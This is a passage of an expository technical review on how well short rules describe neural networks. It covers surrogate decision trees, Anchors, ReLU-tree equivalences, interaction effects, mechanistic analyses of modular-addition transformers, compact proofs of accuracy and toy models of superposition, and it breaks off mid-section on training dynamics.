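The last column is calculated from the others. With two classes, a tree and a network that are both wrong about a case must give the same answer, so the share of cases where both are wrong is the sum of their error rates minus their rate of disagreement, all divided by two. The heart disease tree repeats nine tenths of the network's errors, which is good evidence that it describes the network and not just the disease. The promoter tree repeats only 40 per cent. It matches the true labels more often (87.6 per cent) than it matches the network (85.7 per cent), so it describes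 the DNA better than it describes the model.

TREPAN's way of generating inputs may contribute to such gaps. It draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, which ignores correlations between features. For a loan model, this could produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the tree may use some of its 15 tests to match the network's output for that applicant. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real test cases, so these inputs do not inflate the figures in the table.

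The trees are short partly because a TREPAN test can check whether at least m of n conditions hold, whereas an ordinary tree tests one feature at a time. The lending tally of Lumadjeng and colleagues, which flags anyone with two of three warning signs, is an m-of-n test. On the protein-coding task, TREPAN's trees average 10 tests, compared with 155 for trees that C4.5 learned from the data with one feature per test. Since one m-of-n test can include many conditions, Craven and Shavlik also counted conditions and found an average of 36 for TREPAN and 155 for C4.5.

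About two decades later, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, applied the idea to images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Each branching point in their tree computes a weighted sum of all the pixels and converts it into a probability of going right:

$$p(\text{right}) = \sigma(x \cdot w + b)$$

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits. The leaves ignore everything about the image except that it arrived, and Frosst and Hinton therefore named the model a "hierarchical mixture of bigots".

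A tree with eight levels of tests scored 94.45 per cent when trained on the true labels, and 96.76 per cent when trained on a blend of the true labels and the predictions of a network that scored 99.21 per cent. The paper does not report fidelity, the share of cases on which the tree and the network agree, but the accuracies limit it to a narrow range. The two must agree on at least 96.0 per cent of the test images, because their error rates add up to 4.0 per cent, and on at most 97.6 per cent, because the tree is wrong and the network right on at least 2.45 per cent. On the harder task of recognising capital letters from numerical measurements, the tree scored 81.0 per cent and the networks it imitated scored 95.9 per cent, so by the same reasoning they disagreed on between 15 and 23 per cent of cases.

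Frosst and Hinton describe the tree as working "in a completely different way" from the network, and propose using it in place of the network when someone needs an explanation. The explanation for one digit still consists of eight tests with 784 pixel weights each. A person can view each test's weights as a picture (one test separates 3 from 8 by checking for ink that would close the loops), but the explanation is much more complex than a rule with one or two cues.

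Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 tests because of a trade-off between fit and length. The 2026 surrogates described earlier, the lending scorecards and the clinical formulas written by a language model, take other forms but involve the same trade-off.

### Rules that hold near one input

A more limited surrogate describes the model only around a single input. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) look for conditions, called anchors, that almost always keep a particular prediction the same when the rest of the input changes. One of their models classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad". The model almost always predicts "positive" if those two words stay and the others change.

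"Almost always" depends on how the other words change. Ribeiro and colleagues define a distribution D of variations on the original input x. For text, they replace words with similar ones of the same part of speech. Let f be the model and let A(z) be 1 if variation z meets the rule's conditions and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(z \mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(z)=f(x)\}\big], \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[A(z)\big]$$

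Precision is the share of variations with an unchanged model prediction among those that meet a rule's conditions. Coverage is the share of all variations that meet the conditions. If 200 of 1,000 variations contain both "not" and "bad", and the model still predicts "positive" for 192 of these, the rule has a precision of 96 per cent and a coverage of 20 per cent.

The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It estimates each candidate's precision by running the model on sampled variations of the input, spends more samples on the candidates that look best, and keeps the ten best at every step. Among the rules that reach 95 per cent precision with high confidence, it returns the one with the greatest coverage. The search always finds a rule, because one that fixes every feature of the input always qualifies, but such a rule amounts to one row of a lookup table.

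Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three tabular datasets covering income, rearrest after prison and loan repayment. They found an anchor for each validation case, then applied it to separate test cases. The averages for two of their three model types were as follows.

| Data | Logistic regression: precision | Coverage | Neural network: precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95.6% | 10.7% | 95.6% | 7.6% |
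| Rearrest | 95.8% | 6.8% | 93.4% | 1.1% |
| Loans | 99.7% | 28.6% | 96.7% | 16.6% |

A typical anchor for the rearrest network is therefore right for about 93 per cent of the people it applies to, and it applies to about one person in ninety. Covering everyone would take at least ninety such rules, and more if they overlapped. Choosing anchors that complement one another helps. For another model of the same data, made of 400 small trees, a single anchor covered 4.8 per cent of people on average, but ten anchors chosen this way covered about half.

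Coverage falls near the boundary between two decisions. The model gave one man in the income data a 57 per cent probability of earning over $50,000. His anchor needed nine of his twelve features, including his race, his country and his low capital losses. The anchor is accurate, but hardly anyone else meets all nine conditions.

A rule that is precise around one input may also not hold for others. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a system that answers questions about photographs on a picture of a dog. The system answered "dog" to nearly any question that began with "What", including "What floor is featured in this picture?", so the anchor for that answer was the word "What". The rule is precise for that photograph, but there is no reason to expect it to hold for a photograph of a kitchen. Surrogates for whole models can also fail when the inputs change, though the failure is harder to see.

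Anchors at least state their conditions, and this seems to help people predict what a model will do. In one study, 26 students predicted a model's output on new cases and could answer "I don't know". On the income data, students who had seen one anchor made predictions for 43 per cent of cases, and all of those predictions were correct. Students who had seen one explanation from LIME, an earlier method that fits a weighted sum around one input, made predictions for 89 per cent of cases, and 68 per cent of those were correct. After seeing a second anchor, students made predictions for more cases, and 87 per cent of those were correct.

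### An exact tree that is too large to use

The surrogates so far are approximate. For many networks, an exact tree exists as well. Neurons that replace negative totals with zero go by the name of ReLU (rectified linear unit). For any given input, such a neuron is either on, and passes its total along, or off. A network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\, v_j\,(w_j \cdot x + b_j), \qquad a_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_j \cdot x + b_j > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

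Once we know which neurons are on, every a is a constant and the network reduces to a weighted sum of the inputs. A tree can therefore test the neurons one after another and place the matching weighted sum at each leaf. With more layers, the procedure is the same, except that the weights in later tests depend on the results of earlier ones.

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, sets out this construction for several kinds of network. With one test per neuron, a tree for d neurons has up to 2^d leaves, so the tree for a first layer of just 64 neurons can have about 18 billion billion. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves the equivalence for ReLU networks without loops and says that finding and storing all the pieces is a challenge. Aytekin makes the broader claim that the result holds for any activation function, but grants that the tree might not be useful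 for smooth functions, where it has infinitely many branches.

Many of the leaves are impossible to reach. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden neurons, of a slightly different type, to compute x² for values of x between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree has 16 leaves, but some of them require x to be both below −1.16 and above 0.32. After he removed such contradictions, 5 leaves remained. The cleaned tree makes the network's behaviour easier to read. Above x = 1, for example, the network outputs 3.47x − 2.83, so for x = 10 it gives about 32 instead of 100. But the tree is no shorter than the network, since it contains 14 numbers and the network has 13. In Aytekin's other example, the tree needs 39 numbers and the network 15.

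Each leaf that remains after contradictory branches are pruned corresponds to a region of inputs where the network is one weighted sum. Counts of these regions therefore help show whether pruning would leave a larger network's tree at a manageable size. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, counted the regions along straight lines through the space of MNIST images. The count stayed close to the number of neurons throughout training, although it could in theory grow exponentially with the network's depth. In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), they extended the count to planes and found about N²/2 regions for N neurons. For a network with two inputs and 96 neurons, that is 4,608 regions. The theoretical ceiling of one region per on-off pattern is 2^96, a number with 29 digits. Training the network to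 memorise random labels increased the count only slightly, even though extra regions should help with that task.

"Surprisingly few" is relative to that ceiling, though. With n inputs, the estimate becomes N^n/n!, which grows very quickly with n and holds only when neurons outnumber inputs. Otherwise, Hanin and Rolnick's bound is 2^N, the same as the ceiling. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the bound for a digit classifier with 96 neurons is 2^96. The counts along lines and planes show that trained networks are much less jagged than they could be, but they don't make it practical to write out the whole tree.

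Aytekin suggests pruning with less computation by deleting every leaf that no training example reaches. The tree then has no more leaves than there are training examples. For a network with very many regions, that could mean tens of thousands of leaves with a weighted sum in each, which is close to a lookup table again. The tree would also have no answer for new inputs that fall into a deleted region.

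### When the rule language is the obstacle

A function with many regions can still have a short description. Hanin and Rolnick recount an example by Matus Telgarsky, in which 3n + 4 neurons produce a sawtooth line with 2^n teeth. With 64 neurons, the line has 1,048,576 teeth, but one sentence can describe it as going up and down in equal steps between two heights. Adding a little random noise to the weights destroys most of the teeth, which may be part of the reason trained networks don't look like this. Similarly, *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M neurons can represent a tree with 2^M leaves. The network can be smaller than the tree because the leaves share its parts.

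Parity is the plainest case. The parity of 20 bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so a tree that tests one bit at a time must test all 20 to determine it. The tree therefore needs a leaf for each of the 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. Allowing some errors barely helps. A tree that tests only 19 of the bits still has 524,288 leaves and is right half the time. To match parity on 90 per cent of random inputs, a tree must test every bit for 80 per cent of them, which takes more than 800,000 leaves.

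A network needs only 20 hidden neurons for the same task. Each neuron receives the number of ones, and the neurons switch on at counts of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 19. With suitable output weights, their sum zigzags between 0 and 1 as the count rises. A tree with m-of-n tests is also short, since 20 tests ("at least one of the bits", "at least two", and so on) separate all the possible counts. TREPAN could not have found that tree because it does not allow such tests to reuse a feature along the same path. A program that chooses one-bit tests by how informative they are would also have difficulty, because no single bit carries any information about parity until the other 19 are fixed.

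Short trees fitted to a model can have poor fidelity for at least three reasons. The model may have no short description, it may have one that isn't a tree, or the search may have missed a short tree that matches the model well. Logistic regression illustrates the second reason. It is a weighted sum passed through a fixed curve, and its formula fits on one line. Its anchors still covered only 6.8 per cent of cases on the rearrest data, because a list of fixed conditions is a clumsy way to express a sum.

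Search failures are easier to fix with access to the model's internals. According to *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024), learning a decision tree from a model's outputs is computationally hard in general. The paper gives an efficient algorithm that also uses the network's activations. The algorithm assumes that the activations encode, in a simple linear way, whether an input follows each path of the tree. Querying a network from outside cannot establish whether it meets that assumption.

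### Adding up combinations of input parts

A group led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes a stronger claim for short descriptions, in different terms. It holds that a network's output on any one input is roughly the sum of a few effects, each belonging to a combination of input parts. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) give the example "sit down and take it easy". The words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", and their combination has an effect on the output that disappears if any of the three is missing. The paper calls this an AND relationship.

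To measure it, they mask parts of the input, replacing them with neutral baseline values. Let v(T) be the network's output when only the parts in set T are visible. The effect of a combination S is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

a quantity that the economist John Harsanyi introduced in game theory. Suppose a review model outputs 0 with everything masked, −1 for "not" alone, −3 for "bad" alone and +2 for "not bad". The effect of the pair is 2 − (−1) − (−3) + 0 = 6, the part of the output that the separate words don't explain. Adding the three effects, −1 − 3 + 6, gives back the +2.

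Ren, Li and colleagues prove that these sums reproduce the network's output exactly on all 2^n ways of masking an input with n parts. They present this as a guarantee of faithfulness, but it is weak evidence about networks because the same algebra works for any function, using 2^n effects to reproduce 2^n outputs. Their substantive claim is that most of the effects are close to zero. For most of the networks they tested, between 10 and 100 combinations were enough to approximate the output. This is much less impressive for small inputs, since 100 combinations is about one in ten of those possible for an input with 10 parts, compared with about one in ten thousand for an input with 20.

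Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, repeated the measurements on a range of networks for tables, images and three-dimensional shapes. They counted an effect as salient if it was more than 5 per cent as large as the largest one, and found that only a relatively small number qualified. In a network that recognises motorbikes from their shape, the light and the front wheel together usually raised the score. They also prove that the list of effects must be short under three conditions:

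- No combination above a certain size has any effect.
- The network's average confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible.
- Its confidence doesn't fall too sharply when parts are masked.

The first condition assumes much of what the theorem is meant to show. To support it, Ren, Gao and colleagues tested three language models with up to 7 billion weights (OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B) on passages from a reading-comprehension test and found that large combinations of words usually had effects near zero. But many small combinations remain even when large ones are ruled out. A text of 100 words contains 166,750 combinations of up to three words. Parity violates the condition completely. If the input is twenty ones and masking turns a one into a zero, all 1,048,575 combinations have an effect, and the largest effect has a magnitude of 524,288, although the output is never more than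 1.

More recent work adds OR relationships, which contribute when at least one of several parts is present. This can shorten the list, since an OR over ten parts would otherwise take 1,023 separate AND effects to express. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) tracks AND and OR effects of each size while an image network trains from scratch. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) studies the interactions that different language models share.

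Each such list belongs to a single input, and Ren, Li and colleagues note that different inputs give different lists. A hundred effects for each of a million sentences would be a short description of a language model only if the same effects recurred across sentences. Ren, Gao and colleagues cite earlier work that found considerable overlap in effects between inputs of the same category, so some recurrence is likely, at least for classifiers.

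The length of a list also depends on the researcher's choices. For the three-dimensional shapes, the input parts were components such as wheels and frames, which people had labelled in advance, instead of the 2,500 points that the network received. Ren, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of salient effects depends on the baseline values as well as the network, and they adjust the baselines within a small range to make the list shorter. The exact match holds for every baseline, but changing the baselines changes the masked inputs that the list describes. For a language model, these inputs include sentences with half their words blanked out, which most people asking how the model behaves do not want to know about.

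## Small networks whose whole computation has been worked out

Methods that work from outside a network describe its outputs but don't show how it produces them. For a few small networks, researchers have worked out the intermediate steps from the weights. These networks are the easiest to describe briefly, because each has a single task with an exact rule and few enough possible inputs for researchers to check their description on all of them.

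### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around, as hours do on a clock face. For example, 3 + 6 = 2 modulo 7, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and scores each of the 113 possible answers. It has 512 neurons and, judging by its published dimensions, about 227,000 weights. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered almost all the others correctly.

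Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents numbers as points on a circle and adds them by adding angles. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is a frequency, and it sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The first layer of weights turns a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles. The attention and neuron layers then combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle:

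$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer c the score

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, and here that happens only when c is the correct remainder.

The sum 3 + 6 modulo 7 can be worked out by hand. With k = 1, each step around the circle is 51.4 degrees. The number 3 is at 154.3 degrees, with a cosine of −0.901 and a sine of 0.434, and 6 is at 308.6 degrees, with a cosine of 0.623 and a sine of −0.782. The first identity gives (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) = −0.22, and the second gives (0.434)(0.623) + (−0.901)(−0.782) = 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The table shows each candidate's score at this frequency and at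 the only two others that give different scores modulo 7.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency would be enough if the network computed without error, but modulo 113, the second-best answer at any single frequency scores 0.998 against 1 for the correct answer, so a small error could put it ahead. Using several frequencies separates the answers much better, because numbers that are close at one frequency are usually far apart at another. The network uses five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and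 no other answer would score more than 2.6.

This rule is short, but it isn't like a stereotype. If we know only the first number, all 113 answers are still equally likely, so a rule based on that number alone would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. The formula requires the exact values of both inputs, and it is short because the same few lines work for every pair.

### What the ablations leave unexplained

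The formula, with one fitted weight for each of the five frequencies, explains 95 per cent of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores (113 for each pair). The network's internal steps also match the predicted ones. The weights between the neurons and the scores consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Along each direction, the predicted function of a + b explains between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' activity.

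Nanda and colleagues also tested the account with ablations, measuring the effect on the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 per cent. When they blocked the ten directions between the neurons and the scores, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

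This last result is only a small improvement, because the loss was already 0.00000024 and the network was almost certain of the right answer. The rule is also not a perfect copy of the network, since the cleaned-up version does the task slightly better than the real one. Some of the remaining 5 per cent of variance may be left over from training and do nothing useful, but a complete description of the network would still have to include it.

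The fit is also looser for individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a formula with a single frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variance. Replacing these neurons' activity with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3 per cent, but the other 79 neurons were left unchanged, so this test doesn't cover them. The account describes what goes into the neuron layer and what comes out, but doesn't explain how the neurons turn the separate cosines and sines into those of the sum.

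The rule describes the finished network but not the network earlier in training. For about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the answers, and a lookup table would have described it better. Accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only after about 9,400 passes, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss with only the five final frequencies left in and found that the circular mechanism had been growing for thousands of passes before accuracy rose. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps pushing weights towards zero, then removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely for grokking, but usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

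A mechanism can therefore be present in the weights without controlling the output. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes an extreme example, in which networks were trained on data with so many wrong labels that their accuracy was only 0.40 per cent. Their weights still contained the circular pattern, and idealised networks built from it scored 95.8 per cent. If both figures refer to the same pairs, the idealised and real networks gave the same answer at most 4.6 per cent of the time. The rule taken from the network's own weights is very good at the task but almost useless for predicting the network's output.

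### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also learn different mechanisms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They call the method of Nanda and colleagues the clock algorithm. When they fixed the attention to give both numbers constant, equal weight, they found another method, which they call the pizza algorithm.

A pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two points. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 11 and 5 all add up to 4 (modulo 12), and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Every possible sum has a line of this kind, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The score of candidate c becomes

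$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle, so the method is weak for numbers that sit opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. In the modulo 7 example, 3 + 6 and 4 + 5 both equal 2. At frequency 1, a clock network gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases, while a pizza network gives it 0.22 for 3 + 6 and 0.90 for 4 + 5.

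To tell the clock and pizza algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues reduced a network's inputs to one circle at a time. For the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the scores and the clock formula explained 75 per cent. That network answered 32.8 per cent of questions correctly with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, because the circles are weak on different pairs of numbers. A network with ordinary attention answered 100 per cent correctly with three circles. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that used neither algorithm and did not arrange the numbers in circles.

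So two networks trained on the same data can give the same answers but need different descriptions. The difference shows up only in their scores and internal activity.

Later work has made the distinction between the clock and pizza algorithms less clear. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined pizza networks without reducing them to single circles. They found that the clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in the scores, while the pizza formula explained 86 per cent. Most of the neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, and this second signal compensates for the pizza algorithm's weakness on some pairs of inputs.

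Yip and colleagues also explain the step inside the neuron layer that earlier work had left open. The neurons for one frequency all respond to the same wave, but each has its own starting angle φ, and these angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is then like adding up thin rectangles to estimate the area under a curve, and the exact area is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

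In the main example, the sum over neurons differs from this area by 3 to 5 per cent on average, so a one-line formula can replace a table of what the layer does to each input. The pattern is common but not universal. Of 151 networks trained from different starting points, 100 had matching input and output frequencies for every neuron.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one more general method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates. In the modulo 7 table, the scores are positive for 1, 2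 and 3 at the first frequency, for 2, 5 and 6 at the second, and for 0, 2 and 4 at the third, and 2 is the only number in all three sets.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their theorem implies that 6 random frequencies modulo 113, or 13 modulo one million, are enough for at least a 90 per cent chance that the correct answer outscores every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score. The description gets only slightly longer, while the lookup table grows from about 13,000 entries to a trillion.

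Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, that the clock doesn't occur in practice. They analysed the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed clock and the supposed pizza, the inputs to the neurons for one frequency form the same flat disc, with two dimensions explaining more than 99 per cent of the variance. They also prove that these inputs cannot form the clock pattern if each neuron adds one wave for *a* and one for *b*, and the two waves' starting angles follow the same distribution.

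This is good evidence that the two kinds of network are more alike inside than Zhong and colleagues thought. The difference they measured in the scores remains, and the weak second signal that Yip and colleagues found may be part of the explanation. Whether the networks share a mechanism also depends on how detailed a description of the mechanism has to be. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a search algorithm that programmers can write with different data structures. The algorithm is the same in each case, but someone editing the code needs to know which data structure it uses.

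The fullest account so far is for an even simpler network, with one layer of neurons and no attention. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained one with 512 neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron settles on one frequency, and its contribution to the scores mixes the correct signal with noise that depends on its starting angle. The neurons together act like a majority vote in which most of the noise cancels. For an idealised version with p numbers, He and colleagues prove that the total score of each candidate is proportional to

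$$-1 + \frac{p}{2}\,[\,c = a+b\,] + \frac{p}{4}\,[\,c = 2a\,] + \frac{p}{4}\,[\,c = 2b\,]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the answer 2 gets 2.5, the false answers 6 and 5 (twice 3 and twice 6) get 0.75, and the rest get −1. The description thus includes the network's characteristic near-misses as well as the correct answer, which "it adds the numbers" does not.

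He and colleagues also replaced the function inside the neurons after training. Their account implies that only the part of the function that treats positive and negative totals alike should matter. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with the absolute value or the square, and fell to about 4 per cent with the total itself or its cube. This is a stronger test than removing a component, because the account predicts which replacements will work.

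A neuron's final frequency depends mostly on its random initial weights, so the exact list of frequencies changes from one training run to the next. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that earlier analyses start from waves and don't fully explain why training produces them. It tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

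Researchers measure how well explanations of these networks fit in many different ways, and it's hard to say how much it should count that an explanation accounts for, say, 95 per cent of the variance. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common test, which is whether an explanation makes it possible to prove, with little computation, that the network is accurate.

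Running a network on every input and counting the correct answers always proves its exact accuracy, but this takes a huge amount of computation and requires no understanding of the network. An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof by showing that the network must behave similarly on many inputs. The proof must assume the worst about anything the explanation doesn't cover, so a shorter proof can usually guarantee only a lower accuracy.

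Gross and colleagues tried this on a network that finds the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The network is a transformer with a single attention head and no separate neuron layer. Its mechanism is simple. It pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies whatever it attends to. They trained 151 such networks, with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent, and wrote 102 kinds of proof. These are some of the results:

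| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Splits the network into separate paths and checks groups of inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also uses the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximates the attention weights cheaply | 2 million | 31.6% |

All four rows describe the same networks, so the guarantees fall because the explanation has gaps, not because the networks perform worse. The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower, so even a partial explanation can be very useful. Gross and colleagues also compared networks using proofs that assume attention varies along a single direction. Guarantees tended to be higher for networks that fit this assumption more closely.

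This test measures fit and length together, much as a description length does. *Evaluating Explanations* notes that the test can score explanations from any method of studying a network's mechanism. But it measures length as the computation needed to check the claim, which may differ from the number of words a person needs to understand it. Gross and colleagues use the test to prove that the network performs the task. Proving that an explanation predicts the network's mistakes would need a different score, which their framework allows.

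Small errors are the main obstacle in larger networks. The attention weights in this example come from multiplying four matrices, and approximating the product by its main direction leaves only a small error. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, the errors were also small, but they had to assume in the proof that these errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

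Depth makes this worse. As a rough illustration, suppose each of 50 layers has an unexplained error of 5 per cent. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 35 per cent. If a proof has to allow for the errors compounding, the signal could be off by a factor of 1.05^50, or about 11. The network may work well in practice, but proving that it does would require a reason why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short reason a person could understand.

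The same gap appears on a small scale in modular addition. With little computation, Yip and colleagues could prove that their area formula was off by no more than 48 to 70 per cent, but the actual error was 3 to 5 per cent. They attribute the difference to not fully understanding how errors from neighbouring neurons cancel. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have since obtained useful proofs for a wider class of similar mathematical operations, but they still write them by hand, which is the main bottleneck for larger models.

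### Five features in two dimensions

In the addition networks, most neurons have one main frequency, so grouping the neurons by frequency is a good start to an explanation. In other networks, single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a small network in *Toy Models of Superposition* to show how this can happen.

The network receives n features, compresses them into a smaller number of hidden values m, and then tries to recover the originals. If x is the list of features and W is the table of weights, its output is

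$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

where b is a list of adjustable constants. Each feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared error between x and x′, with more important features counting for more.

When most features are present most of the time, the network uses its m hidden values to represent the m most important features, each in its own direction, and discards the rest. When features are rare, it represents more than m of them by letting their directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. With two hidden values and five equally important features, each present 5 per cent of the time, the directions are 72 degrees apart and point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

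The table shows the effect of the overlap by listing what the network would recover if every direction had length 1 and the constants in b were zero.

| Features present | Recovered 1 | Recovered 2 | Recovered 3 | Recovered 4 | Recovered 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

If only feature 1 is present, the network recovers it clearly. ReLU removes the negative interference with features 3 and 4, and slightly negative constants in b can remove the remaining 0.31s. But if features 1 and 3 are present together, the strongest output is feature 2, which is absent. This error matters less when features are sparse. If each feature is present 5 per cent of the time, two or more appear together on only 2.3 per cent of inputs, so the network gains more from storing extra features than it loses from confusing them. The arrangement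 would not work if each feature were present half the time, because two or more would then appear together on 81 per cent of inputs.

Superposition is a problem for any description that gives each hidden value or neuron its own rule. If feature 1 points along the first axis of the pentagon, the first hidden value is 1 when feature 1 is present, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. A value of 0.31 could mean feature 2 at full strength, feature 5 at full strength, or feature 1 at about a third. The rule "this value detects feature 1" would therefore be wrong, and an accurate rule would have to include all five features. The hidden values in this example aren't neurons, because no fixed function acts on each one separately, but Elhage and colleagues argue that the same kind of packing can explain neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

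The network still has a short description. It stores five features as directions 72 degrees apart, and each direction has a clear meaning even though the individual hidden values don't. Writing that description requires knowing the directions, and Elhage and colleagues knew them because they had designed the features. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so researchers have to estimate the directions with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

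Elhage and colleagues showed that a trained network can store features in superposition and, in limited cases, compute with them in that form. They suggest that real networks may be noisy imitations of much larger ones in which each feature has its own neuron. But they write that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and that the neat shapes may be partly a quirk of the toy model. Features in real data also differ in importance and frequency and are often correlated, and they say there is no complete theory of how that changes the geometry.

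## How well simple statistics predict a network as it trains

The modular addition networks began by memorising answers and ended with a mechanism that can be described in a few lines. Networks trained on photographs or ordinary text usually change in the opposite direction, with a few simple statistics predicting their outputs well near the start of training and less well near the end. A fidelity score for such a network therefore depends on when in training it was measured, and tends to be highest before the network can do much.

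### Simple classifiers come first

Most networks train by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on a random batch of examples. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) compared networks at each stage of training with a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values and chooses between two answers by whether the total is above a cut-off. One task used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as birds and trucks. The network had to determine whether a photograph came from the first five categories or the last five.

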